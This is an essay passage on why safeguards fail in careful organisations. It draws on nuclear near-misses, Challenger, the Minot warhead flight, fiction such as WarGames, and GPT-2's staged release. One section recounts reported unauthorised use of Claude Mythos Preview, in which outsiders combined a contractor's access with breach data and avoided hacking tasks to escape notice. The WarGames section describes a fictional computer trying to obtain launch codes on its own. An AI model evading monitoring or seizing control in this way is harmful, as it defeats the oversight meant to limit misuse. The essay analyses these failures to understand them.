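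Anthropic and the government have each won in court so far. In August, a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September, a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

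Anthropic holds that the government should be able to block an unsafe model and that a company should be able to refuse a military use. These positions are compatible, and together they mean that a dangerous use goes ahead only if both the developer and the state agree to it. The appeals court's decision makes it riskier for a company to keep the power to refuse, because the government can treat that power itself as a threat.

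## Why do safeguards break down inside careful organisations?

Whether a company or a government decides who gets a dangerous capability, people have to carry out the checks every day, and even organisations that take safety seriously sometimes fail to do so. Since the 1980s, researchers have disagreed about whether good management can make such failures extremely rare or some systems will eventually fail however well people run them.

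### Normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In *Accidents, Normal*, a later summary of the theory, he attributes the meltdown to four failures that happened together. Three had occurred before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one alone. Together, the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and reduced the flow of emergency cooling water, which made things worse. More than half the core melted, and all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not worked out what was wrong.

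Perrow argued that accidents are unavoidable in the long run, even if they are rare, in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. He called these "normal" accidents. Interactive complexity means that small failures can combine in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot quickly understand. Tight coupling means that the system has so little slack that a failure in one part spreads before anyone can stop it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, while a university is complex but has enough slack to find a substitute for an absent teacher. A nuclear power plant has both properties, and Perrow put nuclear weapons in the same group.

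The two properties also require conflicting styles of management. Tight coupling requires central control, because there is no time to debate. But in a complex system, operators need freedom to act, because they are the first to notice something odd. Perrow doubted that one organisation could do both. He concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign systems that could kill hundreds of people at once.

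Perrow's theory explains fewer famous disasters than one might expect. He excluded Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical leak and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger because he thought they resulted from large, avoidable mistakes.

### High-reliability organisations

In the mid-1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, noticed that some organisations doing dangerous work had far fewer accidents than expected. They studied air traffic control, an electricity company and two nuclear-powered aircraft carriers (Bourrier, 2011, *The Legacy of the High Reliability Organization Project*). Unlike Perrow, who had worked mainly from documents about accidents, the group spent much of its time watching people do ordinary work.

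The group found that leaders in these organisations prioritised safety as much as performance, that staff learned from near misses, and that people and equipment had backups. They also found that the culture let authority shift in an emergency. Orders on a carrier normally come from the top, but even a junior sailor who sees a danger can halt flight operations. If that is right, an organisation can combine central control with local judgement after all.

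However, the group chose organisations for their good records. To show that these practices caused the good records, it would have had to compare these organisations with similar ones that had accidents. Perrow made the same complaint about accident investigators, who blame the conditions they find at a damaged plant without checking whether undamaged plants have them too.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, criticise both schools. They argue that the Berkeley cases do not contradict Perrow, because those systems are not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft well apart to leave time to correct mistakes, and a carrier in peacetime can postpone flights in bad weather. But they consider Perrow too pessimistic, because the only engineering remedy he considered was adding backups. Engineers can also remove a hazard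 or simplify the design, and they can limit the damage from accidents they did not predict, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats.

### Sagan's test

Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using formerly classified records of American nuclear forces. Strategic Air Command (SAC) looked like a favourable case for the high-reliability school, since it had money, strict discipline and every reason to prevent an accident. Sagan nevertheless found many more near-accidents than outsiders had known about. He describes several from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his published debate with the political scientist Kenneth Waltz:

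- SAC put nuclear warheads on nine of the ten test missiles at a base in California, then launched the tenth on a test it had scheduled earlier. Nobody considered that Soviet intelligence might know about the warheads and mistake the test for an attack.
- Officers in Montana rigged their Minuteman missiles so that they could launch them without outside help. Someone later altered the evidence to keep this from senior commanders.
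- The air defence command heard that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a training tape that simulated an attack.

Commanders did not change the relevant procedures after any of these incidents, and they repeated risky operations during another nuclear alert in 1973. Sagan thought self-interest helped explain why they learned so little. Senior officers prefer to blame a junior operator because this protects them and costs less than changing the system. Junior operators know this, so they have good reason to hide mistakes.

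Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better. But no American nuclear weapon has exploded by accident, which a defender of high-reliability theory could call a success. Sagan partly agreed, writing in the passage reproduced in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* that the military had done better than anyone could reasonably have expected, and that the problems came from the limits of organisations in general, not from incompetence. Either good safeguards or good luck could explain the absence of an explosion. The near-accidents show that individual safeguards often failed, but not how close those failures came to disaster.

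La Porte replied that the two schools were not rivals and that his group's work followed on from Perrow's. Perrow disagreed, and suspected that the Berkeley researchers had become too close to the people they studied. Rochlin had already worried that the label "high reliability" implied a fixed standard, and suggested "reliability-seeking" instead. The new label makes the theory easier to defend against Sagan's examples, because an organisation can seek reliability and still have failures, but it also makes the theory harder to disprove.

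### How extra safeguards can reduce safety

One of Sagan's examples is a safeguard that could have caused the disaster it was meant to prevent. The United States had a radar station at Thule, Greenland, to warn of Soviet missiles. If the station went silent, commanders would need to know whether its communications had failed or the Soviet Union had destroyed it. The air defence command therefore installed sensors to detect a nuclear explosion, and the Strategic Air Command (SAC) kept a B-52 circling overhead to report what had happened.

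The B-52 carried hydrogen bombs. If it had crashed at the base and a bomb had exploded, the radar, the sensors and the bomber would all have seemed to confirm a Soviet attack. According to Sagan, nobody at SAC headquarters or the Pentagon had imagined this. The bomber that crashed in Greenland in 1968 was flying this mission, but its bombs did not produce a nuclear explosion.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan warned that this could backfire in three ways:

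- **Shared causes of failure.** An addition can disable everything else. Institutional Investor relays his example of an aircraft with two extra engines, which is less likely to lose all its power but more likely to have an engine explode and bring it down. Similarly, each extra guard might be an infiltrator who helps the attackers.
- **Reliance on others.** People check less carefully when they expect a colleague to check too. Sagan called this "social shirking".
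- **Greater risk-taking.** People who feel better protected may take more chances, which can cancel out the protection.

The nuclear security researcher Matthew Bunn agreed that these effects exist, but showed in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) how much depends on their size. In one of Sagan's models, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each extra guard would reduce it by a fixed proportion. The table gives the chance that at least one guard stops an attack, assuming that guards succeed or fail independently.

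| Guards | Effectiveness falls by 15 points per extra guard | Falls by 15% | Falls by 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a site should stop at two guards. If shirking costs only 5% per extra guard, six are much better than two.

Bunn added that larger forces also have advantages. Guards who expect to lose may run away, while a larger force may stand and fight. A site also needs enough people to apply the two-person rule, and one traitor among 20 guards does less damage than one among five. But a site that hires in a hurry may weaken its background checks. Nobody had published data on how strong any of these effects were, so Bunn proposed measuring them in mock attacks.

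Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms, including shared causes of failure. A simulation can show that the reasoning is coherent, but not how often extra guards make a real site less safe. Sagan's argument is therefore a good reason to examine each added safeguard, but not to oppose adding safeguards in general.

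### Normalisation of deviance

A safeguard can also weaken without anybody deciding to weaken it. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), by the sociologist Diane Vaughan, describes how this happened at NASA. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of Challenger's booster rockets, causing the shuttle to break apart shortly after launch and killing its crew of seven.

Two rubber rings, called O-rings, sealed each joint. Engineers had designed the joints so that hot gas would not damage the rings, but after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, they found that gas had eroded one. They studied the damage, decided that the ring had enough material to spare and the other ring would serve as a backup, and kept flying. Later flights caused more damage, and it was sometimes worse. Each time, engineers and managers compared it with the damage they had already accepted and again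 judged the risk acceptable. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance.

The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised waiting for warmer weather because cold might stiffen the rings, but they could not prove this from their data. When NASA managers challenged them, the company withdrew its advice. After years of successful flights with damaged rings, the engineers in effect had to prove that the launch was unsafe, when NASA should have had to show that it was safe.

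The backup ring also illustrates Sagan's point about risk-taking. NASA formally stopped treating it as a reliable backup in 1982, but people still found it reassuring.

Vaughan found that managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and believed the shuttle was safe to fly, contrary to the common view that they knowingly broke the rules to meet a schedule. Budget and schedule pressure still mattered, because it helped shape what people considered normal.

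Normalisation of deviance is much easier to recognise after an accident than before one. Dulac and colleagues note that at any time the shuttle had more than 3,000 waivers allowing it to fly with potential problems that NASA had not fully resolved. If NASA had waited to resolve them all, it would never have launched. Bourrier asks how an organisation can distinguish adjustments that improve safety from those that erode it. One partial answer is to have someone outside the team review each change, since the team may no longer find it strange.

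### The missiles that left Minot

In August 2007 the Air Force was moving cruise missiles from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. A B-52 carried twelve at a time, six under each wing. Staff were supposed to replace every nuclear warhead with a harmless payload before the flight. On 30 August, a B-52 flew to Barksdale with six nuclear warheads, and nobody on board or at either base knew.

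The error began when staff at Minot decided to send a different pylon, whose parts were closer to their expiry dates. The Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008) explains that they changed the movement plan but not the documents that crews used daily. The crews therefore collected a pylon from the old list, with warheads still in its missiles. The only way to see from outside whether a missile has a warhead is to look through a small window.

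The table combines the board's account with the one in *The Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (Spencer, Ludin and Nelson, 2012), a study for the Air Force.

| Safeguard | What should have happened | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Markings | Conspicuous signs identify missiles without warheads | No written standard existed, and Minot had gone from placards and orange cones to one sheet of paper |
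| Crew opening the store | Check every payload before doing anything else, which takes about 45 minutes | The crew did not check properly, and helped to attach the trailer while the check was supposedly under way |
| Towing crew | Check the payloads again | The crew did not check |
| Security checkpoint | Notice nuclear weapons leaving the storage area | Guards assumed that the load was not nuclear |
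| Aircraft crew chief | Check the payloads before accepting them | The chief had no training in nuclear weapons and signed without checking |
| Loading crew | Check the safety status of each missile | The step had disappeared from the checklist at some point in the previous ten years |
| Flight crew | Two officers inspect all twelve missiles | One officer looked at one missile, on the pylon without warheads |

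The aircraft then stood unguarded at Barksdale for nine hours, until a crew there followed its checklist, looked through the windows and found the warheads.

Most of these safeguards failed for the same reason, although they looked like independent checks. Everyone believed the load was harmless, so nobody thought checking it mattered. Each group could also assume that an earlier one had checked, which is the shirking Sagan described. The crews were unsure what the rules required, and some thought "verify" did not mean a physical check. Spencer and colleagues write that the crew chief had no duty to check missiles on a supposedly non-nuclear flight, whereas the Defense Science Board held that the same checklist applied whatever the payload.

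The procedures had weakened gradually, much as Vaughan described at NASA. Crews once signed for each weapon by serial number whenever it changed hands. The Air Force had dropped this rule for bomber weapons but kept it for land-based missiles. Bases were supposed to send local changes to headquarters for review but seldom did. Inspectors missed the decline, partly because some inspections covered only one aircraft. Larry Welch, the retired general who led the board's inquiry, told senators that the scope of inspections had become "too thin", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nuclear Inspections Lacking*. But more inspections were not a complete solution, and about three and a half years after the incident the board recommended reducing their number, as Kristensen reports in *Defense Science Board*.

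The Minot incident was not a normal accident in Perrow's sense, because the failures did not interact in a mysterious way and there were many hours to correct them. Any one of the crews could have found the warheads with a proper check, as the crew at Barksdale did, which supports the high-reliability school's view that training and discipline matter.

The board took a similar view. It blamed a loss of focus after the Cold War, including the abolition of SAC in 1992, and wrote that the nuclear forces had previously performed competently "for decades". Sagan's evidence from 1962 suggests this claim needs qualifying. The board also found that the land-based missile force had stayed "tightly focused" on its mission, but the Minot missile crew fell asleep on duty only five months after the report first appeared.

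The Air Force's response partly fits Sagan's account of blame. It disciplined people up to the rank of colonel for the Minot flight, but no generals. Then it emerged that the military had also sent Taiwan classified missile parts labelled as helicopter batteries. Taiwan noticed the mistake in January 2007, but the United States acknowledged it only 14 months later, after repeated requests. After the two incidents, the Air Force's civilian head and its top general had to resign.

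### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement.

Anthropic confirmed much less than Bloomberg reported. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". It had found no sign that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected Anthropic's own systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

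The rest comes from Bloomberg, which cited an unnamed person and saw documents, screenshots and a live demonstration. By this account, the group belonged to a private online forum interested in unreleased models. One member worked for a contractor that evaluates models for Anthropic. The group combined that member's access with information from a data breach at another company and worked out where to find Mythos. The source said the group had used Mythos regularly, but not for cybersecurity work, and could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

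The live demonstration is good evidence that the group could use Mythos, but much weaker evidence of what the group had done with it. The group reportedly avoided hacking tasks to keep Anthropic from noticing, so a lack of suspicious requests would prove little. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) attributes the access to a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's controls.

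If Bloomberg's account is right, the incident resembles a normal accident in that a leak at one company and a contractor's access at another were each manageable, but together opened a route that apparently nobody had foreseen. But the system was not tightly coupled. The failures did not spread too fast for people to stop them, and the access reportedly continued for two weeks.

Sagan's argument about extra guards fits better. Anthropic brought in contractors to test the model and partners to defend important software, and each addition gave more people a possible way in. David Lindner, a security executive quoted in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), thought that thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access and that a leak was "bound to happen". He also concluded that China must already have the model, but one group's success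 doesn't show that anyone else found the same route.

High-reliability theory suggests a different weakness. Sailors on a carrier build shared habits by training together under one command, but Anthropic cannot build the same habits among a contractor's staff. It can set security requirements, check that contractors meet them and limit what each can access. Normalisation of deviance is harder to apply, because the group reportedly gained access on the day of the announcement, before anyone had time to grow careless with this model. The vendor's general practices may have slipped earlier, but no public evidence shows whether they did.

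The comparison with Minot and Three Mile Island fails for a more basic reason, which is that the people who used Mythos were looking for a way in. An accident requires several weaknesses to coincide by chance, so even badly run systems can go years without a disaster. An intruder can search for weaknesses that work together and try again after each failure, so a long record without accidents is little evidence that a system can keep intruders out.

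## What do fictional safeguards show about real ones?

Nuclear and biological disasters are rare, so people who design safeguards have to imagine many of the ways those safeguards could fail. Novelists and film-makers imagine failures too, though mainly to entertain. Some of their stories describe a safeguard in enough detail to compare it with real procedures, and one film may have influenced American policy.

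### The bomb under the laboratory

In Michael Crichton's novel *The Andromeda Strain* (1969), a satellite brings a deadly microorganism to a small town in Arizona. Scientists study it in a secret underground laboratory. If the organism breaches containment, a nuclear bomb will destroy the building after three minutes unless the one scientist who has the key cancels the explosion. The military chose him because he is unmarried, on the theory that single men make the best decisions in such a crisis.

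The team then discovers that the organism feeds on energy, so the explosion would help it grow. The organism mutates into a form that no longer harms people but eats through the laboratory's seals, which starts the countdown. The man with the key is in a section where he cannot use it. He climbs through a shaft defended by automatic dart guns and stops the countdown with less than a minute left.

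The bomb's designers assumed that a nuclear explosion would kill any organism. They also restricted the wrong act by requiring a key to stop an automatic explosion. Locks on real nuclear weapons make an explosion hard to start.

The biosafety rules for real laboratories require nothing like this bomb. The accidents in Beijing and Atlanta also began less dramatically, with staff who wrongly believed their samples were dead. The novel is closer to real life when the team misses an urgent message because a sliver of paper has jammed the bell on the machine that receives it.

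But real safeguards have sometimes created new dangers, as when the nuclear-armed bomber monitoring the radar station in Greenland crashed. *The Air Force versus Hollywood* (Burr, 2010) calls the practice of keeping such bombers in the air "an accident waiting to happen". Two years before the Greenland crash, another bomber had crashed in Spain and spread radioactive debris, and the United States nearly lost one of the plane's bombs off the coast.

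### Bombers that nobody can recall

In Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler's novel *Fail-Safe* (1962), faulty equipment sends an attack order to a group of American bombers. Beyond a certain point, crews must ignore any voice that tells them to turn back. An enemy could be imitating their commanders, so they ignore the president when he orders them back. After they destroy Moscow, he has New York bombed to persuade the Soviet Union that the attack was a mistake.

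In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), a deranged general sends his bombers to attack under "Plan R", which lets a lower-ranking commander retaliate if an enemy has killed the country's leaders. The crews set their radios to reject any message without a three-letter code that only the general knows. He kills himself, but another officer works out the code from his doodles. By then a missile has damaged one bomber's radio, so its crew never hears the recall. Their bomb sets off a Soviet "Doomsday Machine" that nobody can switch off.

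In both stories, a rule meant to stop the enemy from faking a recall also blocks a real one. A stricter rule would make a fake recall less likely to succeed but a real one more likely to be blocked.

The Air Force's actual system, "positive control", gave some protection against this. Bombers flew to a holding area and turned back unless they received an order to attack, so a crew with a broken radio would normally return home. The fictional crews have already received an attack order, so they continue if they hear nothing.

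In 1963 and 1964, the Air Force made a documentary, *SAC Command Post*, apparently to rebut such stories. According to the film, an unauthorised launch could not trigger nuclear war. The Air Force seems never to have shown it. Burr suggests that a film advertising readiness for nuclear war may have become awkward when President Johnson was seeking calmer relations with Moscow.

The documentary omitted some important facts. According to Burr, bomber crews had some ability to use their weapons on their own initiative. President Eisenhower's administration had also begun to authorise nuclear use in advance for emergencies, a closely guarded secret that Burr compares to Plan R. The Diplomat's *Dr. Strangelove and the Insane Reality of Nuclear Command and Control* (2018) adds that most nuclear weapons in the 1960s had no coded locks, and that dozens of officers could have launched the first American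 master plan for nuclear war.

*Dr. Strangelove* was therefore right that someone other than the president could have started a nuclear war. Its portrayal of recall has less support, since none of this evidence shows that real crews would have rejected a properly authenticated order to return. The question does not apply to ballistic missiles, which cannot be recalled after launch.

The two stories resemble each other partly because they are not independent. Kubrick adapted *Dr. Strangelove* from Peter George's novel *Red Alert* (1958), and *Fail-Safe* was similar enough to that novel to cause a plagiarism lawsuit.

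In *What I learned since I stopped worrying and studied the movie*, Lindley (2009) recalls the defence analyst John Pike telling him that *Dr. Strangelove* teaches everything there is to know about nuclear strategy. Lindley considered this only a mild overstatement. The film explains some of the logic well, such as why the Doomsday Machine cannot deter an attack if the Soviet Union keeps it secret. But viewers cannot learn from it how likely a general like the one who orders the attack was to pass the Air Force's screening.

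### Officers who hesitate in WarGames

*WarGames* (1983) opens with a missile crew receiving a launch order that they don't know is a test. One officer cannot bring himself to turn his key. Free Press Houston's *War Games* (2007) recounts that 22% of crews fail to launch in these tests, so the military puts a computer in charge of launching.

A teenager, David Lightman, later connects to the computer by telephone while looking for video games and starts what he thinks is a game of nuclear war. The computer shows commanders a simulated Soviet attack that they mistake for a real one, then tries to find the launch codes to finish the game. Lightman and the computer's designer stop it by making it play noughts and crosses against itself until it learns that nobody can win.

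The 22% figure is less alarming than the film's officials think. Either officer can prevent a launch, so if officers decided independently, a refusal rate of about 12% would be enough to produce it (1 − √0.78 ≈ 0.12). The test also counts every refusal as a failure, though the same refusals would have been the safeguard working if the order had come from a false alarm. Replacing the officers with a computer makes a launch more certain whether the order is valid or mistaken.

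The historian Paul Edwards, quoted in *Is this a game, or is it real?*, wrote that the computer has no "comprehension of, nor stakes in, reality". A human officer has both, which is a good reason to want one in the launch centre even if some officers hesitate.

In MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, the film's co-writer Lawrence Lasker recalls General James Hartinger saying that the Defense Department kept trying to get humans "out of the loop" to save time. This is one man's memory of a conversation decades earlier, and the United States did not hand its missiles to a computer. There is firmer evidence of a real parallel to the film's false attack. In November 1979, a training tape made a simulated Soviet missile attack look real on American warning displays, much as another tape had caused a false warning during the Cuban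 missile crisis.

The break-in also drew on expert advice. Willis Ware, a computer scientist who had led a study of military computer security in 1970, told the writers that supposedly isolated systems could still be reached from outside, because staff left connections open so they could work from home at weekends.

### The 1984 directive on computer security

*WarGames* is often credited with prompting National Security Decision Directive 145, an early US policy on computer security. The main events were:

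| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 June 1983 | President Reagan watches the film at Camp David |
| 8 June 1983 | Reagan reportedly asks General John Vessey, the country's top military officer, whether it could happen |
| About a week later | Vessey reportedly replies that the problem is "much worse than you think" |
| 29 August 1983 | A working group meets to rewrite a 1977 policy on protecting telecommunications |
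| 17 September 1984 | Reagan signs the directive |

The White House's *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983) confirms the screening and an 8 June meeting with congressional leaders, which was mainly about an economic summit and arms talks. The exchange with Vessey comes from journalist Fred Kaplan's book *Dark Territory*. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* repeats it but cites Kaplan, so it is not independent confirmation.

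The official papers describe a more ordinary origin. According to a routing sheet attached to an early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), a member of the National Security Council staff convened the group to revise the 1977 policy. Neither the draft nor the published directive mentions the film. GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985) found that the directive was also in line with recommendations from a House subcommittee.

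Reagan's aides describe the film's influence differently. One wrote in The Washington Times (2018) that it was the only film he knew to have affected Reagan's thinking in office. But Mark Weinberg, who watched it with Reagan, told MEL Magazine that films did not shape the president's policies on the Soviet Union or nuclear weapons. Both could be right if the film changed only Reagan's thinking about computers.

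*WarGames* therefore seems likely to have brought computer security to the president's attention, but nobody has shown that there would have been no directive without it. The film's most plausible influence was on the decision to cover computers as well as telecommunications, which the routing sheet describes as a significant change.

The final directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), required agencies to secure systems that handled classified information and called for protecting other sensitive government data in proportion to the threat. It put the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) in charge of much of the work. In October 1986, a new steering group issued a further policy under the directive, *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information in Federal Government* (1986).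 Congress later limited the NSA's role because of concerns about civil liberties.

The technology lawyer Kevin Bankston told MEL Magazine that legislative committees also watched clips of the film while considering the first federal laws against hacking. These laws addressed break-ins like the teenager's, but not the film's other warning, about letting a computer replace the officers.

### Only a number in Person of Interest

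In the television series *Person of Interest* (2011–2016), the programmer Harold Finch builds "the Machine", which analyses surveillance data to predict terrorist attacks for the US government. It also predicts ordinary murders, which the government ignores. Finch and a former CIA agent, John Reese, try to prevent these murders. For each case, the Machine gives them only the Social Security number of someone who will be either a victim or a killer.

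Finch restricted the output to protect privacy. An official cannot use the Machine to read a rival's messages, and someone who intercepts an answer learns only one number. In a later storyline, however, the operators of Samaritan, a competing system, can ask it questions, and they use it to hunt their opponents. Narrow interfaces in AI products limit misuse in much the same way as the Machine's restricted output.

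But Finch and Reese can't tell from the number what will happen, when, or how certain the Machine is. They have to find out by following people, breaking into homes and copying phones. The restriction keeps the Machine's data private, but it also makes Finch and Reese collect more data themselves.

It also makes errors hard to notice. In the episode "Relevance", a government agent finds evidence that a man he helped to kill may have been innocent, and his superiors try to kill him for asking about it. In "SNAFU", the Machine malfunctions after a restart and identifies people who pose no threat. The team can't tell a wrong number from a right one without investigating. An output with reasons or a confidence rating would reveal more private information but be easier to check.

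In the 2010s, Chicago's police tried something much cruder, a list of people whom a computer program rated as likely to be involved in a shooting, as either victim or offender. RAND researchers studied an early version and found that people on the list were no more likely to be shot than similar people not on it, but were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The police may have been treating a warning about risk as a list of suspects.

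The Machine is also far more accurate than any known system. A real system that wrongly flagged one person in a million would still produce about 330 false alarms in a country of 330 million people.

### The SCP Foundation's containment procedures

The SCP Foundation is a fictional secret organisation that captures dangerous objects and creatures that science cannot explain. Volunteers have written its files on a shared website since 2008. A typical file gives the "special containment procedures" before describing the object, so the reader has to guess why the rules are needed.

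The earliest file, SCP-173, appeared on the message board 4chan in 2007. It describes a concrete statue that moves only when nobody is looking at it, and kills people by breaking their necks. At least three people must enter its cell together, and two must watch it at all times so that if one blinks, the other can still see it. In the video game *SCP – Containment Breach* (2012), the lights fail and the statue escapes because none of the watchers can see it in the dark. Real two-person rules have the same weakness when one cause affects both people.

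Each file assigns its object a class. The three main ones are easiest to understand by imagining that someone locks the object in a box and leaves:

| Class | What happens to the box |
|---|---|
| Safe | Nothing, as long as people leave it alone |
| Euclid | Nobody can be sure |
| Keter | The object probably gets out |

The classes measure how hard an object is to contain, not how much harm it could do. A button that would destroy the world is "Safe" if it does nothing until someone presses it. The distinction is useful because real danger depends on both factors, which biosafety levels take into account.

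Staff also have clearance levels, usually numbered from 0 to 5. The highest belongs to the council that runs the Foundation, and passages in many files are hidden from readers without clearance. Secrecy reduces leaks, but people are more likely to break a rule if they do not know what it is for. In *There Is No Antimemetics Division*, a novel by the British author qntm that began on the site, some objects erase themselves from people's memories, so staff cannot remember which dangers they are supposed to contain. Real institutions can also lose track of dangerous material, as the NIH did with its vials of smallpox.

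In many files, harm to people is a routine part of containment. "D-class" staff, often prisoners condemned to death, clean the cells and test the objects, and the files record their deaths in the same flat language as equipment failures. The Foundation defends this by saying it protects humanity. If an escape would do enough harm, a simple calculation of expected harm would justify almost any cruelty that makes an escape less likely. That calculation doesn't account for whether the people who suffer consented.

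Real researchers have experimented on prisoners. In the 1940s, for example, scientists infected inmates of an Illinois prison with malaria to test drugs. Federal rules have restricted research on prisoners since 1978. Real containment usually imposes much milder burdens, such as the isolation of hundreds of people after the SARS infections in Beijing.

### How a safeguard could fail, but not how often

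A story can reveal a gap in a procedure even if its events are unlikely. A rule for rejecting false orders might also reject a real recall, and its designers should check for this even if a general is unlikely to go mad. The story is useful in this way only if its sequence of events is possible. A jammed bell is worth checking for, but a laboratory can learn very little from an organism that feeds on a nuclear explosion.

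Stories cannot show how likely a safeguard is to fail, because writers choose to depict the times when one does. Few people would watch a film about a missile crew's uneventful shift. Official films can have the opposite bias and show safeguards working, as *SAC Command Post* did.

Writers also prefer dramatic causes. In the 1980s, dishonest employees with authorised access were a greater source of computer crime than teenagers with modems, but teenagers make better heroes. Reliable figures were scarce. In an October 1983 memo, the White House lawyer Roberts (1983) noted that the FBI had no accurate statistics on computer crime.

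Records of real accidents can put limits on the probability of a disaster, which no number of films can do. Hertsgaard's *Q&A* with the journalist Eric Schlosser cites his finding that at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons were in significant accidents between 1950 and 1968. None caused a nuclear explosion. If each weapon had the same independent chance of exploding, that record would be compatible with a chance of up to about 0.25% per weapon. The assumption is crude, since several weapons could be in one accident and some accidents were much worse than others.

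Experts sometimes use fiction to make people take a danger seriously. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, calls this the "WarGames Effect". He told MEL Magazine that advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two 1998 films about objects on course to hit the Earth, wanted people to stop laughing at the idea. Experts can bring attention to a neglected problem this way, as Ware did after years of warning the Pentagon about computer intrusion. But these experts are also advocates who choose which danger the audience sees.

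Viewers may have few other sources of information about the technology in a film. *Meryl Alper on Citations and Elision* (Alper, 2016) quotes the media scholar Stephanie Schulte, who found that most Americans in the early 1980s learned about the internet from the news and works like *WarGames* before they used it. Someone who had never used a modem would have had trouble telling which parts of the film were realistic.

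## How much time does staged access buy?

Past releases can help an AI company estimate how long a restriction will last. Restrictions on AI models tend to be temporary, because rival developers build similar models and some publish the weights. Staged access may still give defenders a head start, a period when they have a capability that attackers don't yet have. The value of that head start depends on what defenders can accomplish before it ends.

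### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it released the smallest of four versions first and the larger ones in stages.

| Date in 2019 | Release |
|---|---|
| 14 February | OpenAI publishes a version with 124 million parameters |
| May | OpenAI publishes a version with 355 million |
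| 20 August | OpenAI publishes a version with 774 million |
| 22 August | Two recent graduates of Brown University publish their own replica of the full model |
| 5 November | OpenAI publishes the full model, with 1.5 billion |

The two graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that others could do the same, and that researchers needed large models to detect machine-written text. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had also tried to reproduce the full model but decided not to publish his version after talking to OpenAI and others. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 in some form.

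OpenAI therefore held back the full model for almost nine months, but its head start lasted only about six months. In November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. Its detector recognised about 95% of the full model's output, but OpenAI considered this too inaccurate to rely on alone.

The lack of misuse is hard to interpret, because the delay may have prevented harm or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. Researchers used the time to study how convincing the text was and how to detect it, but they had nothing to repair, since a software update can't stop people from believing a well-written lie.

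### Repairing flaws before attackers find them

The head-start argument is stronger in cybersecurity because programmers can remove a software flaw for good. If they fix it before attackers get an equally powerful tool, attackers won't be able to use the tool to exploit that flaw. In *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) gave the example of 271 flaws that Mozilla found in its Firefox browser with Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla has fixed them, so attackers can't use them against people who have updated their browser.

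A toy example shows how much the speed of repair matters. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and defenders repair a fixed share of the remaining ones each week. After eight weeks, about 43 flaws are left if they repair 10% a week (100 × 0.9⁸), and about 66 if they repair 5% (100 × 0.95⁸). Suppose also that attackers get the tool after eight weeks and have a 2% chance of finding each remaining flaw, independently of the others.

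| Flaws repaired each week | Left after 8 weeks | Left after 16 weeks | Chance that attackers find at least one, starting at week 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 87% |
| 5% | 66 | 44 | 74% |
| 10% | 43 | 19 | 58% |

Defenders who repair 5% of the flaws a week need 16 weeks to get about as far as those who repair 10% a week get in eight, so doubling the speed of repair helps about as much as doubling the head start. However, attackers need only one flaw, so in this example repairing more than half of the flaws reduces the chance of a breach by only a third. The example is optimistic because it assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that every user installs each repair at once.

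### What Glasswing found and what people repaired

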